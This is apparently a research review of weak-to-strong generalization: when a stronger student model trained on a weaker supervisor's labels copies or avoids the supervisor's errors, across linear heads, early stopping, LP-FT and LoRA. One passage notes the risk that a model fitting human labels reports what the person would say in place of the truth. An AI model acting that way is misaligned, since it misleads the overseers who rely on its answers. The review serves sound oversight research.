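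A variation on the example shows how far this reply goes. Suppose the supervisor can't separate whether the product worked from the length of the review, so that its only features are a and the sum b + c. Trained on correct labels, it learns 2a + 0.5(b + c), with an error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Compare two students:

- One has a and b as separate features but doesn't have c. On correct labels it would make no errors, so it really is better equipped for the task than its supervisor. On weak labels it learns 2a + 0.5b and has an error of 0.25, half the supervisor's.
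- The other has a, b and c as separate features. It would also make no errors on correct labels, and it can express more than either of the other models. On weak labels it copies the supervisor exactly and has an error of 0.5.

A student can be better than its supervisor and still be unable to copy it, which answers the claim that it must be merely different. But the student's better features only raise the limit on how well it can perform. The gain still comes from the missing c, and it disappears when the student is given more ability. I think the objection is right about the mechanism in this simple theory, even though it doesn't undermine the gain itself.

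A student that has c can still improve if something makes it slow or unlikely to use c. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) analyses a classification task in which the strong model can fully represent the weak one, but the direction that determines the correct answer is more prominent in the strong model's features. The strong model's advantage therefore comes from learning that direction most readily rather than from an inability to represent the weak model.

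Medvedev and colleagues remove even that advantage. Their supervisor and student are both networks with a frozen layer of random units and a trained output layer. The units come from the same distribution, but the student has many more. The supervisor trains on unlimited correct labels, so its only errors come from having too few units. The student starts from zero, trains on the supervisor's answers, and stops early.

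The supervisor's errors are mostly spread over directions in which the inputs vary little, and the student learns those directions last. Stopping training at the right moment keeps the student from learning them. In simulations with 16,384 units in the student and 16 to 256 in the supervisor, the student's error was roughly 1.18 times the supervisor's error to the power 1.85, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 would then produce a student with an error of about 0.017. But the simulations used the best stopping time for each supervisor, and finding that time requires correct labels. When training continued to the end, the student copied the supervisor and the gain disappeared. A larger student is therefore not enough by itself here either. Early stopping is needed to keep the student from copying the supervisor's errors, as the missing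 feature did in the review example.

Someone who only wants a more accurate model may not care whether the student is stronger or just different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates whether complementary knowledge, which one model has and the other lacks, explains how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75%. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the two models complement each other.

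The distinction matters more when the supervisor is very weak. Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any student of a certain kind can improve, even with excellent pretrained features. On the same scale, if the supervisor's error is L, then

student's error ≥ ¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾L²

A supervisor with an error of 0.5 can't produce a student with an error below about 0.19, and for a supervisor at 0.9 the minimum is about 0.65. The result requires that scaling down the supervisor's answers would not make them more accurate, and that scaling down the student's would not make them fit the weak labels better. Least-squares training on unlimited data ensures both, and so does early stopping from zero in the student's case. (The original review supervisor doesn't qualify, because its scores are too large and shrinking them by about a quarter would improve them.)

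This bound applies to a linear head that starts from zero, but not to a student that starts from a useful answer. If the supervisor ignored b and gave 2.5a + c, a head trained from zero on a and b would learn 2.5a and make no use of b. A student that already gave b some weight before training could keep it. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a similar case, in which pretraining has taught the student a hard skill that the supervisor lacks, and the supervisor's labels teach it an easier, more specialised one. After one step of training the student has both skills, but too much training on the weak labels can make it forget the hard one. Full finetuning and LoRA can benefit in this way if the pretrained model already has a useful answer to the task. A new head on frozen features has to learn its answer from the weak labels, however capable the pretrained model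 is.

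## Which supervisor errors pass through a limited student?

Limiting the student blocks only the supervisor errors that its available features can't express. How much harm an error does has no effect on whether it is blocked, so a harmful error will pass through if it is simple.

The review example shows this if we take a different feature away from the student. The correct score is 2a + b and the supervisor gives 2.5a + b + c, where a is warm wording, b is whether the product worked and c is length. Length is the easiest of the three to compute, and whether the product worked is probably the hardest, since it takes some understanding of the review. A crude student might therefore have a and c but not b. It learns 2.5a + c, which keeps both of the supervisor's mistakes and drops b, which the supervisor had weighted correctly. Its error is 0.5² + 1² + 1² = 2.25, compared with the supervisor's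 1.25.

It can be hard to guess which errors a student will find simple. Take a set of yes-or-no questions where half the correct answers are yes, regardless of the question's length, and compare two supervisors:

- The reversing supervisor gives the wrong answer to the longest 30% of questions and the right answer to the rest, so it is 70% accurate.
- The yes-saying supervisor answers yes to the longest 30% and gives the right answer to the rest. Half of its answers to long questions are right by luck, so it is 85% accurate.

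Suppose the student is a linear head with two features, the correct answer (+1 for yes, −1 for no) and whether the question is long (1 or 0). Its best fit to the reversing supervisor is 0.4 × answer, with no weight on length. This has the right sign on every question, so the student is 100% accurate. Its best fit to the yes-saying supervisor is 0.7 × answer + long. On a long question whose correct answer is no, this gives −0.7 + 1 = 0.3, which means yes. The student therefore repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes, and its accuracy stays at 85%.

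The student therefore does better with the reversing supervisor, even though that supervisor is worse. The head can copy the yes-saying supervisor just by adding a bonus for length, but to copy the reversing supervisor it would need a feature that combines length with the answer, which it doesn't have. A large model's frozen features might well include such a combination, and then the head could copy both supervisors.

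### Errors made easy or hard to copy

Burns and colleagues ran experiments that controlled how easily the student could copy its supervisor. They recorded the internal features of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Each supervisor was a linear head that could use only the first k features, and the student was a linear head that could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the extra features no weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

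The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, a sign of shared mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a small penalty on their weights.

The experimenters then flipped some of the correct labels at random, so that the labels were exactly as accurate as in the first version. The student was substantially more accurate than these labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor was before the flips, so it had averaged out the random flips but kept the supervisor's pattern of errors.

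Limiting all these students to linear heads did little to block the supervisors' patterned errors, because the students had every feature that produced those errors. This is close to a worst case, since a supervisor that is a separate small model usually has some features that a head on the large model can't reproduce.

Burns and colleagues also built sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model but with the errors in different places. They flipped random labels, the labels of the longest or shortest prompts, or the labels on which the ceiling model was least confident or most confidently correct. The students' results varied widely. With a real weak model's errors, students often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. They learned the errors much faster when these were on the longest prompts, so unlike the two-feature head above, they could evidently combine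 length with the answer. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout, but this result is not very reassuring because human errors are rarely so random.

The most extreme test made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the loss still helped on several tasks. The students knew as much about the tasks as before, but the added sentence gave them an easier way to match the labels. A tighter limit on the student probably wouldn't have helped much, since a word in the prompt is about as simple a feature as a language model can have.

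### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, especially on questions that the supervisor got wrong. If spare capacity were what lets a student copy its supervisor, larger students should have agreed more. The students were fully finetuned without early stopping, so the larger ones were not deliberately restricted. One possible explanation is that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited finetuning data.

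Another explanation is that the larger students knew more. When a supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, any student that disagrees with it is right. A small student may give the same wrong answer because the question is hard, without having learned anything from the wrong label. To separate the two explanations, we could train a second copy of each student on correct labels and count only the errors that this copy avoids. Either way, the result is evidence against using a model's size to predict how much it will copy.

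The trend may also not last. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting small language models, so the results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. If a model already represents what a person would say about each input, it can fit that person's labels by reporting the expected verdict instead of the truth. This would be a milder version of the experiment with the answer in the prompt. A linear head might not prevent this either, because the expected verdict could be one of the frozen features.

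### Errors from missing features

Two theories describe more exactly which errors pass through a linear head. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study errors that arise because the supervisor lacks a feature it needs. Both models are linear heads with a ridge penalty on frozen features. Each model also has a set of principal features, which are roughly the directions that its training sample represents reliably. The result concerns the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the same model trained on correct labels:

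difference ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

Here y is the list of correct labels for the n examples that the supervisor labels for the student. P_w keeps the part of y that the supervisor can express with its principal features, so I − P_w keeps the part the supervisor misses. P_s keeps the portion of that missing part that the student can express. The student therefore falls short of its potential where it has a feature that the supervisor lacks.

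In their worked example, the correct label y has a variance of 1, and the supervisor's only useful feature mixes y with an unrelated quantity z of the same variance. For one such mixture, a supervisor trained on correct labels predicts 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error is 0.4² + 0.49², or about 0.40. The student's useful feature is y itself, so after training on the supervisor's predictions, it predicts 0.6y on new inputs, with an error of 0.16. The student drops the z term but still underestimates y by 40%, because the labels it learned from contain only 0.6y.

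The student in this example also has a very large number of pure noise features, which let it fit the supervisor's labels almost perfectly on the training examples, including the part due to z. But the noise is different for every new input, so what the student memorised has almost no effect on new inputs. This is called benign overfitting. A training error near zero therefore doesn't show that the supervisor's errors will pass through. The misfit on new inputs is about 0.24, which is also the amount by which the student beats its supervisor, as the misfit theorem would predict.

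With a ridge penalty, P_s keeps a fraction of the component along each direction instead of all or none of it. The fraction is λ/(λ + β), where λ is the average square of the student's features along that direction and β combines the penalty with a similar effect from the noise features. With β = 0.1, the fraction is 91% when λ is 1 and 9% when λ is 0.01. An error along a direction where λ is much larger than β therefore passes through almost whole, however serious it is.

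The overlap P_s(I − P_w) depends only on the two models' features, so its size can be calculated without any labels. Xue and colleagues tested whether it predicts how well a student will do:

| Student | Supervisors | What the student trained |
|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a chemistry model | 150 small chemistry models | Linear head |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into features | 22 other models of this type | Linear head |
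| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | All weights |

A smaller overlap went with a lower student error in all three cases. This held even for Qwen-7B, where the theory doesn't strictly apply, and among smaller supervisors whose size predicted little. Part of this correlation may arise because a supervisor with a smaller overlap has fewer gaps and so makes fewer errors. Each comparison kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor, so the results support using the overlap to choose a supervisor but don't show that it can be used to choose a limit on the student.

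### Errors from noisy training

A supervisor can have every feature it needs and still make errors, because its own training labels were few and noisy. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analyse this case for linear heads with no penalty. They assume that both models can express the truth almost exactly, so that noise causes most of the error. The supervisor's features span d_w directions and the student's span d_s, with an overlap of d_o. If the student gets N weak labels, the error due to noise is proportional to d_w for the supervisor, and for the student it is proportional to

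d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)

In the directions the student shares with the supervisor, the student learns the supervisor's error in full, and more weak labels don't help. In the other directions, the supervisor's error acts like random noise on the labels and averages out as the number of weak labels, N, grows. The paper's example is a supervisor that identifies a car's make from its bodywork and a student that looks at the logo. The supervisor's errors about bodywork have little to do with logos, so the student can't learn to predict them.

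Suppose d_w is 200, d_s is 100 and the student gets 1,000 weak labels. With an overlap of 10, the formula gives 10 + 0.1 × 190 = 29, or about 15% of the supervisor's error. With an overlap of 90, it gives 101, or about half. In simulations with these numbers of directions, the student could beat its supervisor at either overlap when noise was the main source of error. But at an overlap of 90, it did no better than the same strong model trained directly on the supervisor's small set of labels. When there was little noise to remove, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

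The two theories are compatible, and in both the student inherits the errors that its own features can express. But they give different advice about how similar the models should be, because they assume different causes of error. Xue and colleagues favour a supervisor that covers more of the student's features, because it has fewer gaps to pass on, while Dong and colleagues favour less overlap, because noise passes through the shared directions. Anyone choosing between supervisors would therefore need to know why each one makes mistakes, and human supervisors presumably make them for both reasons.

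Dong and colleagues also tested their theory on real data. In one experiment, the student was a head on the features of CLIP, an image model, and learned to estimate people's ages from photographs. The supervisors were heads on five ResNets, an older family of image models. The student's PGR tended to be higher when the estimated overlap was a smaller fraction of the supervisor's directions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The models have different numbers of features, so the experimenters aligned them with a random matrix, which scrambles any real correspondence. All five overlap estimates are within 0.2% of the product of the two models' direction counts divided by the smaller feature count. The estimates therefore reflect how many directions each model uses and give almost no evidence about whether the models share any. Stronger evidence comes from adding noise to the supervisor's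 age labels, which raised the PGR, as the theory predicts.

### Errors tied to the background

Some supervisors rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do fairly well by using the background, but it then does badly on a cow in the desert. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies whether a student inherits this kind of error.

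In their model, a minority of examples have an unusual background. Let p be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, q its share of the data that the supervisor labels for the student, and r its share of the test data. The result is simplest when the student has plenty of weak labels and represents backgrounds in a way unrelated to the supervisor's. The error that comes from the spurious correlation is then proportional to

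supervisor: (r − p)²

student: (q − p)²

with the same constant in both. Suppose that the test data are balanced (r = 0.5) and the supervisor trained on data with a 10% minority (p = 0.1). The supervisor's figure is 0.16. The student's is 0 if its own data also have a 10% minority, but 0.16 if somebody has balanced them. Balancing the student's data, which sounds like an obvious improvement, would therefore remove its whole advantage on this part of the error.

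A student that doesn't represent backgrounds as the supervisor does picks up the supervisor's average error over the data it is given. That average is smallest when the student's data has the same mix of backgrounds as the supervisor's training data. This is because the supervisor's errors are smallest around the average background in its training data, just as a line fitted to noisy points is most accurate near the middle of those points.

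A mismatch can also leave the student worse than its supervisor. With p = 0.4, q = 0.1 and balanced test data, the supervisor's figure is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. If the two groups' backgrounds are distinct enough, the student's higher figure outweighs all its gains elsewhere, no matter how many weak labels it has.

The theory covers linear heads with numerical outputs and assumes that both models can express the truth exactly. The supervisor relies on the background only because its training sample was small and noisy, and it would stop if it had unlimited correct labels. A human supervisor with a settled prejudice is different, because more data might not change their mind. A student whose features can express the prejudice could then learn it even if the two datasets had the same mix.

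Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on four image datasets, using pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models and training only the heads. In one dataset, waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. The minority of images that broke such patterns made up at most 5% of each original training set. When the supervisors had trained on this imbalanced data, students given equally imbalanced data beat them on average, and the gain shrank as the students' data became more balanced. When the supervisors had trained on balanced data, balancing the students' data helped. Every student had the same kind of limit, so the limit alone did not determine which errors passed through.

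The same paper proposes a remedy that doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. After the usual training, the student trains again on only the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the weak labels less heavily. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, imbalance and model pair. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on one of everyday objects.

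When the supervisor's data were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, selecting confident examples tended to reduce the minority's share, which partly restored the supervisor's original mix. Without the selection step, accuracy there was 8.6 points lower on the worst-performing group of bird photographs. Students retrained on fewer examples with unusual backgrounds did better on such examples, presumably because the supervisor had labelled them least accurately.

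## What happens when only a linear head is trained?

Training only a linear head is the limit on the student that theory describes best. It also takes little compute to test, because a researcher can compute a frozen model's features once and reuse them. In language models, students that train only a head have so far mostly not been more accurate than students that train all their weights on the same weak labels. In image models, whether they are more accurate depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

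### The cost of frozen features

Burns and colleagues measured this cost on some of their language tasks, using the features from the large model's final layer.

| What was trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A head on the original features, with correct labels | 72% |
| All weights with weak labels, then a new head with correct labels | 78% |
| All weights, with correct labels | 82% |

Guessing would score 50% because the two answers are equally common. Freezing the features lowered the score from 82% to 72%, and the head scored below 72% when trained on weak labels.

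The 78% is more surprising. Finetuning on weak labels improved the features, so a linear head could recover more of the correct answers from them, which closed six of the ten points. Yet the finetuned student itself scored noticeably below 78%, although its own last step is also a linear head on those same features. The two heads differ only in the labels they were trained on, so much of the harm from the weak labels was in the final step.

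Burns and colleagues suggest using this by first finetuning on weak labels, to make the right answer easier to read off, and then looking for that answer with a method based on linear heads. But the head that reached 78% learned from correct labels. A new head fitted to the weak labels would probably end up close to the one that finetuning already produced, so the second stage needs some other way of choosing between heads.

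Full finetuning also gave better results than the separate runs in which only heads were trained, though the trends were otherwise similar. In those runs, the supervisor was a head on a small frozen model, and both it and the student's head trained for up to 200 epochs with no weight decay. These runs can't isolate the effect of limiting the student, because freezing the small model also changes the supervisor and the mistakes that the student might copy.

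### An old image classifier as supervisor

Burns and colleagues also trained heads on image models, with AlexNet as the supervisor and ImageNet as the task. The students were heads on two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without class labels. Using DINO addresses a concern about the language experiments, where the large model's pretraining text may have included similar questions and their answers. The team trained the heads on 40,000 images, about 40 per class, and tested them on another 10,000.

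| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (supervisor) | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Head trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Head trained on correct labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet. The ViT, which has the better features, beat it by more (7.6 points against 4.1) but also fell further short of its ceiling (10.7 points against 3.0). Better features therefore helped the head less with AlexNet's labels than with correct ones.

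The ceilings here are for the limited student, and the experiment had no fully finetuned student for comparison. It shows that a head can improve on a real supervisor with systematic errors, but not that freezing the features was the reason. Later work on images also trains only a small part of the student. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025), ResNet and ViT models supervise a CLIP student, which learns either a linear head or a prompt, meaning a few learned input vectors.

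### Probes on Llama 3 8B

EleutherAI ran the closest thing to a direct contest on language models. Its supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and its student was Llama 3 8B, and it scored them by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. The baseline student trained its adapters for three epochs and stopped early according to its score on held-out weak labels. Against this, EleutherAI set two kinds of probe, both fitted to the supervisor's labels on features from layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers:

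- Logistic regression, which is a linear head with a probability output, had a ridge penalty of 0.01.
- A nearest-neighbour probe found the 50 training examples whose features were most similar to the new input, and predicted from their weak labels. This isn't a linear head, but it also leaves the features frozen.

A stronger penalty makes the logistic probe more limited. Using more neighbours does the same to the nearest-neighbour probe, because each prediction then averages over a wider region, until every input gets the same answer.

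EleutherAI tried using the probes' predictions as final answers, and also tried dropping the 10% of training examples on which probe and supervisor disagreed most before training the student. In a third method, it trained the student on the probe's predictions instead of the supervisor's labels. All three did poorly compared with ordinary training on weak labels. The probes occasionally beat the student on a dataset, but on some others their PGR was too low to appear on the graph.

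Changing the settings didn't fix the probes' poor performance. On a few datasets the nearest-neighbour probe kept improving beyond 50 neighbours, but on most it got steadily worse. Where the logistic probe worked at all, it did best with a penalty of around 0.01. Features from the middle layers were slightly better than those from early or late layers.

The probes may have copied the supervisor, or the frozen features may have lacked something the tasks needed, and the results don't separate these explanations. A probe fitted to correct labels would have shown how large the second problem was. The 72% that Burns and colleagues found suggests it could be considerable, although they used different models and the final layer. The baseline's adapters also limited what the student could learn, so the experiment compared a tight limit with a looser one.

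### Fitting the head first

If training only a head is too restrictive and full finetuning is too free, an obvious compromise is to train the head first and then finetune the whole model. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied this method in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* and called it LP-FT, for "linear probing then full fine-tuning". They trained on correct labels and tested on unfamiliar data, such as sketches of objects that the model had learned from photographs.

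Averaged over ten datasets, full finetuning was more accurate than training only a linear head on test data like the training data (85% versus 83%), but less accurate on unfamiliar data (59% versus 66%). LP-FT, which trains the head first and then finetunes the whole model, beat both methods. It was about 1 point more accurate than full finetuning on familiar data and 10 points more accurate on unfamiliar data.

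The proposed explanation is that a new head usually starts with random weights, so its early errors are large. Full finetuning corrects these errors partly by changing the features, but only for the kinds of input in the training data. The features for those inputs then stop being consistent with the features for other inputs.

Suppose the correct answer is 2(x + z), and pretraining has already given the model the feature it needs, x + z. The head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 1. In all the training data, z is 0. With the feature frozen, the head learns v = 2, and the model is right on every input.

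Full finetuning can also change b, the weight on x inside the feature. The training data gives no information about the weight on z, so that weight stays at 1. With small gradient steps, v and b rise together until v × b = 2, which leaves both at √2. The model is then right on its training data, but it gives 1.41z where the answer is 2z. LP-FT avoids this by setting v to 2 first. That leaves no training error, so the second stage changes nothing.

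With weak labels, however, some error always remains, and it contains the mistakes that the head kept out. Take the notation of the gain formula, in which t is the truth, e is the supervisor's error, and "out" marks whatever the head's features can't express. Once the head has fitted the weak labels as well as it can, what is left over is

w − s = t_out + e_out

With correct labels, e_out is zero and the second stage learns only t_out, the part of the truth that the head missed. The second stage also learns e_out, the supervisor's mistakes that the head excluded, when the labels are weak. If it trains until it fits all the weak labels, the student copies the supervisor. Stopping at the head is better than that whenever the mean square of e_out is larger than that of t_out.

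Burns and colleagues tried LP-FT on their language models and found no improvement over plain finetuning. This is weak evidence, because they describe the experiment as preliminary and not carefully tuned. But two features of their setting also suggest that LP-FT would help little there. Their test questions resembled their training questions, which is where LP-FT helped least even with correct labels. Their heads also started from the weights that the pretrained model used to predict the tokens "0" and "1", rather than from random weights, so there may have been less distortion to prevent. LP-FT could still be useful if people label only the cases they find easy and the student has to answer harder ones, because the test questions would then differ from the training questions.

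### Human labelling mistakes

Heads look much better in the literature on label noise, which studies training data with wrong labels and usually involves no supervisor model. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) compared a head alone with LP-FT, using three sets of pretrained features, on CIFAR-10N, a set of small images in ten classes labeled by human annotators. About 40% of the labels in the dataset's "worst" version are wrong.

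| Features | Clean labels: head | Clean labels: LP-FT | Worst labels: head | Worst labels: LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 90.17% | 95.94% | 85.32% | 71.88% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels | 92.54% | 94.11% | 87.85% | 65.00% |
| DINOv2 (small version) | 96.09% | 98.23% | 91.14% | 67.42% |

LP-FT outperforms training only the head in every comparison with clean labels, but does worse in every comparison with the worst labels. On the ImageNet features, the worst labels lower the head's score by about 5 points and LP-FT's by about 24.

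The order reverses because the two methods have different weaknesses. The head is limited mainly by its approximation floor, which puts it nearly 6 points behind LP-FT on ImageNet features. But it has only about 20,000 weights to fit 50,000 labels, so it can't memorise many of the mistakes, and training it doesn't change the features. LP-FT removes most of the floor, but it trains more than 20 million weights, enough to memorise the wrong labels individually.

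The crossover lies between the extremes. On the ImageNet features, LP-FT still beat the linear head with the most accurate set of human labels (92.03% to 89.18%), and the two were level on one of the intermediate sets. The crossover also depends on the size of the floor. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the head on ImageNet features was more than 10 points behind LP-FT with clean labels and still a point behind with noisy human labels.

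Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman explain in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (2022) why a head can resist mistakes so well. They study contrastive pretraining, which teaches a model to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Under their assumptions, these features have one strong direction for each natural group of images and are weak in every other direction. The correct labels lie mostly along the strong directions. Random mistakes are spread over as many directions as there are examples, so the head can easily fit hardly any of them. Noise of variance σ² adds at most about σ²k/n to the head's squared error, for k groups and n examples, plus a remainder that is small when the groups are compact and distinct. With 10 groups and 50,000 examples, the main term is 0.0002σ².

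The proofs cover Gaussian noise and random label flips. The same argument gives a much worse result when the supervisor mislabels a whole group. If oranges are one of the groups and the supervisor labels every orange a vegetable, the error lies exactly along a strong direction, and the head will learn it as readily as it would learn the correct label.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

So the CIFAR-10N result carries over to systematic errors only in part, and Zhu and colleagues provide a way to measure how much. Suppose we collected many labels for each input from the same source. The data contain a signal that points to the correct label if that label would be the most common, however many individual labels are wrong, but not if a wrong label would be the most common.

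They prove that if inputs without a usable signal make up a share ε of the data and there are K classes, then no training method can guarantee an excess error below (K − 1)/K × ε from the noisy labels alone. The human mistakes in CIFAR-10N turn out to be mild by this standard. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ε is at most 4% for the worst labels, even though 40% of them are wrong. This agrees with what happened to a head on the full DINOv2 features, which fell from 99.25% with clean labels to 95.71% with the worst ones. (They estimated ε by comparing two heads, one trained on clean labels and one on noisy ones, so a mistake that no head could express would not have counted.)

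A supervisor model is a much harder case. It always gives the same answer to the same input, so wherever it is wrong, the wrong label is the most common one. If it gets 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong, ε is 30%, and no method can guarantee an excess error below 15%. A limited student may still do better on a particular task, but only because its restrictions happen to suit that task. The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove for ordinary training doesn't help here, because it assumes that the student can express the best predictor of the noisy labels, which in this case is the supervisor itself.

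In experiments on CIFAR-10 with artificial label errors, the DINOv2 head scored 99.11% when half the labels were wrong at random, but only 74.67% when half were wrong in a way that depended on the image. Random errors do less harm with ten classes because they are spread across nine wrong labels. Even when 80% of labels are wrong, the correct label is still the most common, appearing 20% of the time compared with about 9% for each alternative.

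Training only a linear head also loses much of its advantage over full finetuning when the mistakes have a pattern. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels* (Ahn, Ko and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on CIFAR-100 with six pretrained image models. By the end of training, with 90% of labels flipped at random, training only the head did better for four of the six models. With 40% flipped to a specific wrong class, full finetuning did better for all six, by roughly 4 to 18 points. When the mistakes depended on the image, neither method was consistently better.

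There is also evidence that freezing the features isn't the only defence. In *Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning*, Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) applied six training methods designed for wrong labels to both a head alone and the whole model. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels flipped to a similar class, training the whole model beat training only a head by about 10 to 14 points for all six methods. Four of the methods need either a small set of correct labels or the error rate, which a person supervising a more capable model might not have, but the other two also gained about 10 points. Training only a head was sometimes better at the highest rates of random error.

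A head can also help find bad labels. Ahn and colleagues first train a head, discard the examples whose labels fit its predictions poorly, and then finetune all the weights on the rest, repeating the selection as the model improves. For one vision transformer with 40% of labels flipped to a specific class, this raised final accuracy to 87%, from 61% with plain finetuning. EleutherAI's filters use a similar idea but did poorly.

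This is probably because artificial flips affect randomly chosen examples, so most images similar to a mislabelled one still have the right label, and the head can identify the wrong one. A supervisor model tends to mislabel similar inputs in the same way, so the head learns the mistake instead of detecting it, and may treat correct labels on unusual examples as errors.

### What frozen features can't learn

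Weak labels can teach the student useful features, as the 78% result suggests, although the comparisons so far treat feature changes mainly as a way for the student to pick up mistakes. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani show how this can happen in a two-layer network, using the earlier example of a student that has a hard skill from pretraining and learns an easier one from its supervisor. They point out that most theory of weak supervision can't describe this kind of learning because it assumes frozen features.

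In their model, the correct label is the sum of two parts, each depending on the input x along one direction:

y = f(x · β_e) + g(x · β_h)

The direction β_e is easy to learn because the label tends to rise or fall along it. The label has no overall slope along β_h. For example, g might be a square, which makes the label high at both ends and low in the middle. The first step of gradient descent depends mainly on the average of label times input, which measures slope, so it finds β_e and misses β_h.

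Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, where reasoning is the hard skill and vocabulary and grammar are the easy ones. In their setup, the supervisor starts from random features and takes one training step on correct labels, which teaches it only the easy direction. The student starts with features that already reflect the hard direction and takes one step on the supervisor's labels. They prove that the student's features then respond to both directions.

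A student with frozen features would skip that step. Its head could use the hard direction, but it would have to build the easy one from its existing features. This is the opposite of the usual worry about weak labels, because the supervisor's labels contain something the student needs but its features don't yet represent well.

The theorem only describes which directions the features respond to, so it doesn't prove that the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor. It also covers only one training step. With longer training the student may forget the hard direction, a risk that doesn't arise when the features are frozen.

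Simulations by Oh and colleagues show that when features can change, the student's performance can depend heavily on the amount of data. Their student was a small network that learned its features from the labels of a supervisor trained on 5,000 correct examples. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted every label and did about as well as its supervisor on new data. With 2,000, it outperformed its supervisor. The decline with further training described earlier appeared in the run with 20,000.

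## Do low-rank adapters keep the supervisor's errors out?

Researchers have hardly tested whether LoRA, which seems like a natural compromise between a linear head and full finetuning, stops a student from copying a weaker supervisor's errors. Most of the favourable evidence comes from experiments with randomly flipped labels, and the one direct test found no improvement.

### What the rank restricts

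Most implementations of LoRA multiply the correction to a frozen matrix W₀ by a constant:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, and the user chooses α to set the size of the correction. The product BA is a sum of r pieces:

BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

Each rank-one piece of a low-rank adapter measures how far the layer's input points along one direction, a, and adds that much of another direction, b, to the layer's output.

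A rank-1 correction may be enough to copy a supervisor's mistake. Suppose the supervisor marks every review containing "not bad" as unfavourable. If one direction in the input to some layer of the pretrained student indicates the phrase, and later layers treat a certain direction in that layer's output as a sign of an unfavourable review, a rank-1 correction can connect the two. It then changes the student's answer on reviews with the phrase but not on other reviews.

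The input direction could represent something much more complicated than a phrase, such as the student's own prediction of what the supervisor would say. Later layers can also turn a simple change into an elaborate one. Limiting the rank of the change to each matrix therefore doesn't limit the complexity of the resulting function. The limit also applies to each matrix separately, so a model with 64 adapted matrices has 64 pieces at rank 1 and 512 at rank 8.

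Researchers who use LoRA for classification often train a new head as well. Such a student can do anything a linear head can if its adapters stay at zero, so it can copy any error that a linear head could.

An adapter's chosen rank is only a rough guide to how much of that rank it uses in training. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports that LoRA corrections often have a much lower stable rank than the setting allows. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of a correction's directions, divided by the squared strength of the strongest direction. If a rank-8 correction has one direction of strength 10 and seven of strength 1, its stable rank is 107/100, or 1.07. Raising the rank setting of such an adapter might change very little.

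### The one direct test

Burns and colleagues tried LoRA to stop their students from imitating weak labels. They found no improvement over plain finetuning, even when they varied the rank. Like their test of LP-FT, this was a preliminary experiment without optimal tuning. They don't report the ranks or the scores, so it's unclear whether LoRA made no difference or made the students worse.

Burns and colleagues' experiments may have left little for LoRA to prevent. On the language tasks, students trained for only two epochs, which gave them little time to memorise individual labels. The researchers also remark that their students were already bad at imitating the weak labels, and that regularisation could matter more for students that fit them well. Their result is therefore a reason not to expect an easy gain from LoRA, but it is weaker evidence about students that can predict their supervisor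 accurately.

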